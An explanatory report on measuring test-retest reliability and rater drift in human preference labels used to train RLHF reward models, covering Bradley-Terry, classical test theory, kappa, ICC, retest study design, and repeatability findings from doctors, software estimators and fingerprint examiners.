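# Test-Retest Reliability and Rater Drift in Human Feedback Used as a Reward Signal

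## Background on human feedback and measurement error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers collect many labels, use them to build an automatic scorer, and then train a language model to earn high scores. This treats each label as a measurement, so it matters whether the same person, given the same two responses a week later, would choose the same one. Psychologists call this property test-retest reliability, and the theory behind it goes back to Charles Spearman's work of 1904. A related problem is rater drift, a systematic change over time in how a rater or a pool of raters applies the standard. A rater is anyone who judges items, such as an examiner, a doctor reading scans or a paid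 annotator comparing chatbot answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on selected prompts and responses. Raters then compare pairs of outputs, and the developers use those choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses with higher numbers, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with. In this last stage, the reward model replaces the raters and scores far more responses than they read.

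A label usually records less than the rater expressed. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters commonly mark a graded scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no tie. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work on Claude, but still reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. A rater who hesitates between points 4 and 5 on that scale can therefore produce opposite labels on different days, while one who moves from 5 to 8, a much larger change, produces the same label twice. The label also shows only which of the two responses the rater preferred, and both may be wrong.

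Developers don't need raters for some tasks, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code, and return 1 or 0. Yet Lambert reports that models trained heavily on such rewards "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". An explanation of opportunity cost, for example, has no answer key, so a person or an AI has to judge whether it is clear and complete. Increasingly, the judge is an AI. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, lists AI feedback and task verifiers beside human annotators and experts as sources of preference labels. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and many teams new to the method skip human data because it is expensive and slow to collect. Human comparisons are also used to evaluate models. On the public site Arena, users see two models'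 answers side by side and vote. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data along with how it was collected, so outsiders have had little chance to check how repeatable such labels are.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo first documented it in 1928, for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item has a positive "worth", and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, the judge picks A three times in four. For reward models it is handier to work with the logarithm of worth, the reward r, which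 can take any value:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, either response is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

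The reward model scores both responses in a pair, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which Lambert derives in full. A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. A label that contradicts a wide gap therefore has a large effect on the fit, even if the rater chose by mistake.

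According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula assumes that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes that a single number captures the value of a response, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two such numbers. Finally, it assumes that choices are independent across pairs, with no annotator-specific effects. The book says these assumptions are "often violated in practice". For repeat judgments, they mean that each response has one fixed value and that choices vary only through random error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this as a stable target. If every label is a noisy sample from the same fixed preference probability, then enough labels will average the noise away.

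Users of the model can fairly reply that nobody takes it literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it deliberately minimal, a local approximation to a complex process. Bradley (1982) also wrote in *Paired Comparisons* that the model usually fitted data well from food and consumer tests, the field where it developed.

The same chapter includes a case where pooling two judges' choices hid their disagreement. The judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Added together, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which suggests little preference among them. A test on the pooled choices found no significant difference between diets (a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom, where 5.99 would be significant at the 5% level).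 But the test for disagreement between the judges gave about 8.5, also on 2 degrees of freedom, indicating that the judges had different preferences. The experiment was small, with fifteen comparisons per judge, but a preference dataset of any size can hide the same kind of disagreement if it pools its raters and drops their identities.

Collecting one label per rater can't show whether raters are inconsistent or consistently disagree with each other. Suppose that raters choose response A over response B 73% of the time. Every rater might pick A with probability 0.73, or 73% of raters might always pick A while the rest always pick B. Both situations yield the same data and the same fitted reward. Asking each rater a second time would distinguish the two cases, because wavering raters would repeat their own choice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), whereas raters with settled opinions would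 repeat it every time.

Inconsistency in an annotator's choices is not necessarily a defect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to variation that reflects no preference, or that follows surface wording and the order of presentation.

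### True scores, error and reliability

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, starts from a simpler equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average score that a rater or measure would give an item over many independent repetitions. The error is the difference between a single observed score and that average.

The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates the equation with students who toss a coin before reporting their age, adding a year on heads and subtracting one on tails. Every report is wrong, but the average of many reports from one student comes close to that student's real age. If five students are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, their true ages have a variance of 2. The coin adds an error of plus or minus one year, which has a variance of 1. Because the coin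 toss is independent of age, the variances add, and the reports have a variance of 3.

Reliability is the share of variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

Averaging ten reports per student cuts the error variance to 0.1 and raises reliability to 2 / 2.1, or 0.95. Reliability also depends on the group, not just the coin. In a class whose true ages have a variance of only 0.25, the same coin gives a reliability of 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. Raters will likewise look more reliable on pairs where one response is plainly better than on pairs of nearly equal responses, even if they are equally careful on both.

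Nobody observes the true score T directly, but we can estimate the reliability, Var(T)/Var(X), by measuring twice. If the true scores have not changed and the errors on the two occasions are independent, the two sets of scores have only T in common. Their covariance is then Var(T), and dividing it by Var(X) gives their correlation, which equals the reliability. But a rater may change their mind between measurements, which violates the first condition, or may remember the first answer and repeat it, which violates the second.

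This scheme applies to preference labels if a label is scored 1 when the rater chose A and 0 when they chose B. The true score of a pair is then the share of occasions on which that rater would choose A. A rater who leans clearly one way on every pair might choose A nine times in ten on half the pairs and one time in ten on the other half. The true scores, 0.9 and 0.1, each lie 0.4 from their mean, so their variance is 0.16. Half the labels are 1 and half are 0, so their variance is 0.25. Reliability is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64.

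Suppose a rater choosing between two responses has a flip rate of 10%, meaning each label has a 10% chance of differing from the choice they would usually make. If they label the same pair again, the two labels will match 82% of the time, because they match when neither is flipped (0.81) or both are (0.01). A developer could truthfully report this rater's reliability as 90% (agreement with their usual choice), 82% (agreement between the two occasions) or 0.64 (Cohen's kappa, if chance agreement is 50%).

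### Four questions about a set of labels

People use "reliable" for several properties of a set of labels, so it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

Repeat agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgment of the same item on a second occasion. Ordinary labelling projects have no reason to pay the same person to judge an item twice unless somebody plans to measure this.

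Agreement between raters is the extent to which different people judge the same item the same way. In a classic case of disagreement, the British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose timings of stars did not match his own. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* reports that later investigators found consistent differences of this kind between observers. Two observers could therefore each be steady and still disagree. The same investigators found that hunger and lack of sleep affected the timings.

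Raters' opinions can change over time, and so can the way they apply an instruction. Lambert describes a typical labelling contract as delivering data in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the first weeks partly spent on calibration. Labels from week one and week six may therefore reflect different standards, even if every rater was consistent within each week. If the whole pool shifts together, agreement between raters can stay high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained strain may shift raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging would not remove the shift. They concede that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. They also point out that the available datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, which makes such a shift hard to look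 for.

Validity concerns whether the right thing is being measured. The American professional standards for testing, which Shepard (2016) discusses, define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. On this definition, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of labels rather than to the labels themselves. The same labels might be good evidence of which answer users enjoy but poor evidence of which answer is true.

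A rater can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is mistaken. Suppose a rater always picks the more confident of two answers and judges 100 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. If the confident answer is correct in 70 pairs, the rater gets 30 wrong. Judging the same pairs a month later, the rater gets the same 30 wrong, with a repeat agreement of 100% and a reliability of 1. Ten more raters with the same habit would all agree, so neither repeat judgments nor majority votes would reveal the 30 bad labels, though a subject expert who checked the answers would find them quickly. The definition of a true score doesn't prevent this, because a true score is an average of the rater's own judgments and includes any consistent bias in them.

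Less obvious cases come from vague instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine annotators choosing the more "helpful" response, with one taking the word to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may show high test-retest reliability even though their labels measure different things. Detecting this requires asking raters how they interpret the criterion, or testing whether the same items function differently across groups of raters.

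The reliability of labels limits their validity. In the classical model, the correlation between observed scores and true scores is the square root of reliability, and labels with random errors cannot correlate more strongly than that with any outside standard of quality. For a rater with a reliability of 0.64, the limit is 0.8, however good their underlying judgment. An auditor can estimate this limit without knowing any correct answers by giving the same raters some of the same pairs again.

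## Designing a repeat-judgment study and choosing a coefficient

Few language researchers measure repeat agreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little detail to work out how long annotators waited before judging again. The figures in those 15 papers are hard to interpret because repeat agreement depends on the wait, as well as on the pairs, the raters and the statistic.

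### Choosing the pairs and hiding the repeats

Retesting a random sample of labels, rather than only hard pairs, gives a reliability figure for the whole dataset. Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own retest on texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, 50 for each of four tasks. That suited their interest in the causes of disagreement, but the results describe difficult items. The choice of items also matters for preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on personal information about the user, raters repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones.

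An auditor who wants to study close pairs can include extra ones in the retest, then weight close pairs and the rest by their real shares of the dataset when calculating overall agreement. Suppose close pairs make up 30% of a dataset, and raters repeat their choice on 60% of close pairs and 90% of the rest. Repeat agreement for the whole dataset is then 81%. If close pairs made up half of the retest, the unweighted figure would be 75%.

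Raters shouldn't know which pairs are repeats. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI responses were, and each saw three of their own pairs again. At least 12 other items separated each repeat from its original, the repeats covered at least three ranges of similarity, and no session began or ended with a repeat. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to catch people who weren't paying attention. This check needs to change for preference judgments, because even a careful rater can only call a tie or guess between two identical responses. A pair in which one response is plainly broken would work better.

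A study can reasonably exclude raters who fail an attention check, but excluding raters because they contradicted themselves raises the repeat agreement it is meant to estimate. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a personality questionnaire, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) removed seven of 423 people because their two sets of answers barely matched, too few to matter much. A labelling project that drops the least consistent tenth of its raters should report repeat agreement with and without them, and also drop their labels from the training data.

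Tiredness can also distort a retest. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning from Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in the reliability of coded data, that judging items again can make annotators careless or lead them to relax their standards. Mixing a few repeats into each ordinary session avoids a long session of only repeated items.

### How long to wait

The main risks are that raters remember their first judgments when the interval is short and change their minds when it is long. *We need more replication research* gives the usual rule that the interval should be long enough for memory and practice effects to fade, but not so long that the person changes.

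Memory and real changes of opinion can both cause large errors in an estimated flip rate. If a rater has a flip rate of 20%, their choices on two independent occasions would match 68% of the time. If the rater remembers and repeats 30% of the first choices, agreement rises to about 78%, and an auditor who ignored memory would estimate a flip rate of 13%. Real change has the opposite effect. *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* (Smith and Stephenson), a study of repeated questions in an American social survey, gives an example in which 10% of people really change their answer and each recorded answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The two answers then differ for 24.4% of people, compared with 18% from error alone. An auditor who treated all the change as error would estimate a flip rate of 14% instead of 10%.

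Smith and Stephenson also point out that a first interview can prompt people to think about the subject, which can change their later answers. The same could happen to a rater who compares two explanations of a medical treatment and then reads about the treatment.

The evidence on memory comes mostly from questionnaires. Smith and Stephenson concluded from the psychometric literature that memory effects are usually trivial after several weeks. Henry and colleagues chose a two-week interval, partly because an earlier study of personality scales had found no clear difference between intervals of two weeks and two months. They also cite a study of single questions, which resemble single labels more than long scales do. In that study, the median correlation between first and second answers fell almost steadily from 0.70 after one day to 0.63 after four weeks. Health researchers disagree more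 widely. *Test-retest reliability of Common Mental Disorders Questionnaire (CMDQ)* notes that some favour 24 to 72 hours and others more than 14 days.

Abercrombie and colleagues found two annotation studies that compared intervals between repeat judgments, one ranging from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. Consistency fell as the interval grew in both, but either fading memory or changing opinions could explain the decline. It is also unclear how long raters remember a pair of chatbot answers. A rater who reads hundreds of pairs a week probably forgets most of them sooner than a volunteer forgets a questionnaire, but may remember an odd or funny answer for longer.

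Two weeks seems a sensible default interval between the first and second judgments. A better plan is to repeat some pairs after a day and others after two weeks. If agreement is about the same at both intervals, neither fading memory nor changing opinions can have had much effect between one day and two weeks. If agreement is lower at two weeks, the auditor needs to collect judgments a third time to find out why. The auditor should also record what raters did between judgments, since new guidelines or a training session could change their answers.

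### How many repeats and how many raters

With n independent repeats, the approximate 95% interval for repeat agreement p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When agreement is near 70%, 100 repeats give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and about 330 repeats reduce it to 5. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, 330 repeats would add about 3% to the labelling work.

Repeats from one rater are not fully independent, because some people are more consistent than others. If each rater supplies m repeats, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two repeats by the same rater, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.1, 330 repeats from ten raters carry as much information as 79 independent ones, while 330 from 110 raters carry as much as 275. If the aim is a figure for the whole dataset, it is therefore better to spread the repeats over many raters.

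Spreading repeats thinly across many raters doesn't identify the unreliable ones. If a rater has a 20% chance of flipping their usual answer on each judgment, first or repeat, they would match themselves on all three repeated items 31% of the time. A rater choosing at random between two options would do so 12.5% of the time. Judging individual raters takes dozens of repeats from each.

Some raters will drop out, so an auditor should recruit extra. Of the 30 annotators who began Abercrombie and colleagues' first task, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. In the mental-health questionnaire study, 49 of 80 patients returned both forms. That study cites guidance that 50 participants is acceptable and close to 100 is ideal. The auditor should also check whether the raters who return resemble those who don't, because conscientious people may be more likely both to return and to judge consistently.

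### Whether to swap left and right

A response's position can affect whether annotators choose it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human preference labels, annotators chose the second response slightly more often than the first, a difference of 5.1%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. Showing the same pairs in both orders would separate these explanations. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did this with people, using sets of 15 pairs and the same 15 reversed.

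A rater who always picks the response on the left would show 100% agreement if the study repeats pairs in their original order, 0% if it reverses the order, and about 50% if it randomizes the order. Real position effects are far smaller, but they can still exceed other sources of inconsistency. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 comparisons when researchers replayed them exactly, but reversing the order changed the winner in nearly 9% of pairs.

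An auditor can measure the effect of position by reversing the order of the responses in a random half of the repeats and comparing repeat agreement in the two halves. The average of the two halves is the agreement to expect when position is random each time, which is the relevant figure if the original project randomised position. Reversing every repeat would exaggerate the effect of position in the training data, and reversing none would hide it.

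Before comparing answers, the auditor has to convert each "left" or "right" into the response it referred to. *LLMAdBench* (2026) explains that when the two responses swap positions, a stable judge reverses its A and B choices and keeps its ties.

### Cronbach's four coefficients

These design choices affect both what the study estimates and how precisely. *Test "reliability"* (Cronbach, 1947) distinguished four quantities that psychologists had all called the reliability coefficient. The four differ in what counts as error.

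Suppose an auditor wants to know how strongly different raters favour short answers. Each rater judges 20 pairs of a short answer and a long one, and the score is the number of short answers chosen. Assume that 40% of the variance in scores comes from raters' lasting preference for short answers, 10% from their lasting reactions to particular pairs, 30% from their mood on the day, and 20% from momentary slips.

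| Coefficient | How to obtain it | Variance not counted as error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Same pairs on a later day | 40 + 10 | 0.50 |
| Equivalence | Two matched sets of pairs on the same day | 40 + 30 | 0.70 |
| Stability and equivalence | A matched set of pairs on a later day | 40 | 0.40 |
| Hypothetical self-correlation | Same pairs at the same moment, which is impossible in practice | 40 + 10 + 30 | 0.80 |

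All four values are correct for the same raters and the same test. An auditor who split the 20 pairs into matched halves on one day and reported 0.70 as evidence of stability would be wrong, because much of that figure comes from moods that will have passed by next week. Cronbach mentions physiological measures that had high reliability between two halves of a test but low reliability on a retest. The instrument may have accurately recorded the person's state at that moment, even though that state was not typical of them.

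A test also has no single coefficient of stability, because agreement over one day and agreement over six months are different quantities. Cronbach therefore asked test authors to report the interval between testings. He advised against applying a coefficient to a new setting unless the interval and the conditions during it were similar.

When an auditor studies the labels themselves, the pairs take the place of the people being tested, and the rater becomes part of the instrument. Cronbach similarly separated repeat agreement from agreement between raters when discussing observers. Repeat judgments by one person show only that person's variable errors, while comparing several people also shows the constant differences between them.

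### A worked study of binary choices

Suppose raters judge 100 pairs twice, two weeks apart, with no ties allowed. They choose A both times in 34 pairs, B both times in 34, A then B in 16, and B then A in 16.

Percentage agreement is 68%. Even two unrelated sets of choices would agree sometimes, though, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which compares agreement with the level expected by chance:

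κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes, Cohen's version calculates p_e from each annotator's own label frequencies. In a repeat study, the two occasions take the place of the two annotators. Raters chose A half the time on each occasion, so p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36.

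To convert agreement into a flip rate, run the earlier calculation for matching labels in reverse, assuming that every pair has the same flip rate e and that errors on the two occasions are independent:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.68 − 1)) / 2 = (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.20

So about one label in five differs from the rater's usual choice. At 68% agreement, the two labels differ 32% of the time, more often than a single label flips, because either one may be the unusual label.

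The agreement rate doesn't determine the average flip rate if flip rates differ between pairs. Suppose raters never waver on 36 of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64. They would again match on 68 (36 + 32), but the average flip rate would be 32%. With independent errors and no change of opinion, 68% agreement is compatible with any average flip rate from 20%, where all pairs have the same rate, to 32%. An auditor could narrow the range by splitting the pairs according to how strongly the rater first preferred one response.

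Sampling error adds to this. The 95% interval for agreement runs from about 59% to 77%, which corresponds to flip rates of 29% down to 13%. If the 100 repeats came from only five raters, with the same ρ of 0.1 as before, the interval would widen to about 52% to 84%, which barely rules out random choice. Analysts usually estimate such intervals with a bootstrap, recalculating the figure on thousands of resampled datasets while keeping related judgments together. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), which compared the same annotators before and after a long task, resampled whole texts 10,000 times. Where raters are the main source of clustering, an auditor should resample whole raters, though five is too few for that to work well.

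### How skew distorts kappa

Suppose each of the 100 pairs contains one answer from a new model and one from an old model, and raters choose the new model 80 times on each occasion. They choose it both times in 64 pairs, choose the old model both times in 4, and switch in 32. Agreement is still 68%. But chance agreement is now 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 0.68, so kappa is 0.

The auditor could instead name the two responses A and B at random within each pair, keeping the names the same on both occasions. The 68 matches would then divide about evenly between A and B, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.36, even though the raters made the same choices. Under the first coding, kappa shows that those choices contain no repeatable information about which pairs the old model should win. The labels still show clearly that the new model usually wins, and a reward model could learn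 that from them. An auditor should therefore state how they coded the categories and how often raters used each one.

Skew also makes some published figures look contradictory. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed 78% of the time on average, but the average Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several judges, was only 0.39.

Percentage agreement has the opposite weakness. If a rater flags a random 2% of responses as dangerous on each of two occasions, the two sets of judgments will agree about 96% of the time, because nearly every response is unflagged both times. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) cautions that rare labels make it easy for annotators to agree that a label is absent. For ordinary binary preferences, it is most informative to report agreement and the flip rate alongside kappa and the category frequencies. For rare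 categories, the auditor should also report how often responses flagged on the first occasion were flagged again on the second.

### Ratings from 0 to 100

Exact agreement is of little use for fine scales, since a rater who gives 71 and then 72 has hardly changed. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability as a ratio of variances. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used. For one rater on two occasions, the main choice is between consistency and absolute agreement:

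ICC (consistency) = V_items / (V_items + V_error)

ICC (absolute agreement) = V_items / (V_items + V_occasions + V_error)

V_items is the variance due to real differences among responses, V_occasions is the variance due to a general shift between sessions, and V_error is the remaining variance. Suppose V_items is 200, V_error is 50, and the rater's scores are 10 points lower on average the second time, which makes V_occasions 50. The consistency form gives 200 / 250, or 0.80. The absolute form counts the shift as error and gives 200 / 300, or 0.67.

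*Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends the absolute form for every same-rater retest, on the grounds that a measure means little if repeated scores don't agree. This is right when a developer trains on the scores themselves or compares responses rated on different days, but too strict when the developer only compares two responses rated in the same session, because a 10-point shift raises or lowers both scores equally and leaves the preference unchanged.

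The standard error of measurement expresses the same error in points on the scale. As Weir (2005), in *Quantifying Test-Retest Reliability Using the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient and the SEM*, notes, it can be calculated from the ICC:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed ratings. In the example, the standard error is 7.1 points with the consistency form and 10 with the absolute form. The standard error can be used to estimate how often ratings will put two responses in the wrong order. If their true scores are 10 points apart and the rater scores both in one session, the difference between the ratings has a standard error of √(50 + 50), or 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the better response will get the lower rating about 16% of the time.

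The choice of ICC form can matter much more than in this example. In a textbook calculation from Human Kinetics' *standard error of measurement*, three forms give ICCs of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.73 for the same data. If the same standard deviation were used for all three, the largest standard error of measurement would be about 60% higher than the smallest.

The ICC also falls when the responses are similar in quality, just as reliability fell in the class of students close in age. This is called restricted range. Henry and colleagues saw a related pattern in their questionnaire, where questions with a wider spread of answers had higher retest correlations. If V_items dropped from 200 to 50, the consistency ICC would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, but the standard error would stay at 7.1 points. *Statistical methods for assessing measurement error (reliability)* therefore recommends the standard error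 and similar measures for comparisons between studies. This advice is especially relevant to a developer whose models are improving, because the ICC may decline as weak responses disappear from the data, even if the raters are as careful as ever.

### Graded preferences and ties

For graded preferences, such as a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", researchers often use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two answers are close but not identical. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the answers, so a change of three points counts nine times as much as a change of one.

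Quadratic weights are a poor fit for a developer who keeps only the direction of each preference. On the eight-point scale, they penalise a move from 5 to 8 nine times as heavily as a move from 4 to 5, though only the move from 4 to 5 reverses the label. Agreement "within one point" is misleading for the same reason. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters repeated their exact score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and came within one point in all 24. That is reassuring for a similarity scale, but on a preference scale some of those one-point changes could have crossed the middle. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses both directional agreement and quadratic-weighted kappa for five-option preferences. Using both is good practice for repeats too, because directional agreement suits binary training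 labels and weighted kappa suits training that uses preference strength.

Researchers must also decide how to count ties when measuring agreement. *MindTailor* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time when ties counted as a category and 81% when ties were excluded. The gap was larger in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas. Two annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time. Both studies measured agreement between different people, but the same calculations apply when one person judges the same item twice.

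Suppose the invented study had allowed ties, with these results for its 100 pairs:

- 45 pairs with the same response preferred both times
- 10 pairs tied both times
- 30 pairs tied on one occasion only, 15 of them on the first
- 15 pairs with opposite preferences

Exact agreement is 55%. Leaving out every pair with a tie gives 45 out of 60, or 75%. Counting everything except a reversal as agreement gives 85%. If A and B were equally common on both occasions, ordinary kappa would be 0.31 and quadratic-weighted kappa 0.40.

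*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used another rule for its retest. All 75 repeated comparisons had begun with a preference for one response, and the study counted how often raters preferred the same response again, so a tie on the second occasion counted as a failure to repeat. The invented study scores 60% by that rule, because raters repeated their preference in 45 of the 75 pairs that began with one. This is the most useful figure for a developer who discards ties before training, because it describes the labels that the reward model will receive.

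The flip-rate formula works only with two categories, so it doesn't apply to the full data. Applying it to the 75% agreement gives a flip rate of about 15%, but only for pairs on which the rater took a side both times. If the study had forced a choice and raters had guessed whenever they would have called a tie, agreement would have been about 65% and the formula would have given 23%. A tie option can thus make the remaining labels look more consistent even when it doesn't change the raters' judgment.

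## How often experts and annotators repeat their own judgments

An auditor who has measured repeat agreement needs results from other raters to compare it with. Researchers have retested doctors, weather forecasters, fingerprint examiners and many other professionals, but far fewer annotators who label data for AI. Nearly everyone in these studies contradicts themselves some of the time. How often depends on what they are judging and on how the researchers count a contradiction.

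### Professionals

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same realistic cases twice. Most came from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, or business. Some repeated a few cases within a single session, while others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between these two designs and between professions. The studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

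Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) report that Ashton's review found an average test-retest reliability of 0.78 overall and 0.73 in medicine. They used these figures in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* to correct their estimates of how accurately people judge. Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021) also found an average of 0.78 in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*. In policy capturing, people judge a series of described cases, such as job applicants, and researchers work out how much weight those people give to each feature. The match with Ashton's average is encouraging, though the two reviews may share some studies.

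Both averages could be too high. Zhu and colleagues found 955 policy-capturing studies, but only 164 had reported test-retest reliability, and researchers with poor results may have been less likely to report them. Of 16 factors that might affect reliability, only two made a difference. Reliability was higher on paper than online, and higher when people said what they would do than when they reported attitudes or perceptions. Preference labels are probably less reliable on both counts, because annotators work online and give opinions.

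A preference label records only which of two responses is better, so it helps to convert a reliability of 0.78 into the same terms. Suppose a professional rates many cases on two occasions, and we pick two of the cases at random. If the ratings follow a normal distribution and the errors are independent, the probability that the same case gets the higher rating both times is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

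where r is the reliability and the arcsine is in radians. A reliability of 0.78 gives 78%, and the medical average of 0.73 gives 76%. By this calculation, a professional of average reliability would reverse more than one in five comparisons between random cases.

Individual medical studies can be much less informative than the average. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, researchers asked four experts to estimate a correlation in young people with autism, then sent them the same questionnaire four and a half months later. Three replied, and one of them skipped questions. Their intraclass correlation was 0.22, with an interval from −0.27 to 1.00, which is consistent with anything from no reliability to perfect reliability.

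Software developers gave very inconsistent estimates of their own working time. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007), in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced developers to estimate how many hours they would need for various changes to a web-based system. The developers each made 60 estimates over three sessions, about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, giving 42 pairs of estimates. The two estimates were identical in only seven pairs. On average, the higher estimate in a pair exceeded the lower one by 71%, and the median difference was 50%. One developer estimated 80 hours for a task and 30 hours for the same task a month later.

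The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, which suggests much more consistency than the 71% difference does. The developers mostly agreed with themselves about which tasks were large and which were small, even when their estimates changed a lot.

Grimstad and Jørgensen published every estimate, so we can also calculate how often the developers would have repeated a comparison. Six tasks make 15 pairs, or 105 across the seven developers. In 83 of the 105 (79%), the developer gave the same task the higher estimate both times. In 11 the order reversed, and in the other 11 the developer gave both tasks the same estimate on one of the two occasions. Excluding those ties, the order held 88% of the time. Many of the comparisons were easy because the tasks ranged from about an hour's work to 80 hours. Depending on the measure, the same estimates are 17% consistent (identical figures),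 79% (same order) or 88% (same order, excluding ties).

Fingerprint examiners did better, at least by the usual measure. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints from that test without being told they had seen them before. Each pair contained a print of the kind found at crime scenes and a cleaner print from a known person. Examiners could identify the two as coming from the same finger, exclude that possibility, or call the comparison inconclusive. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions.

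Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. The examiners usually changed their minds about whether a print held enough information to decide, and much less often about whose finger had made it. An examiner who is unsure the second time can answer "inconclusive", but a preference rater who has to choose between two responses can only repeat the first choice or reverse it.

The researchers knew which prints matched, so the study also shows how often experts repeat their mistakes. Examiners repeated none of their four wrong identifications but 30% of their wrong exclusions. In the first test, the retested examiners had wrongly excluded only 8.8% of matching pairs. They were therefore more than three times as likely to wrongly exclude a pair they had wrongly excluded before as they were to wrongly exclude a typical matching pair. Asking the same person again would have exposed most of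 these errors, but the repeated ones would have looked like reliable judgments.

### Annotators

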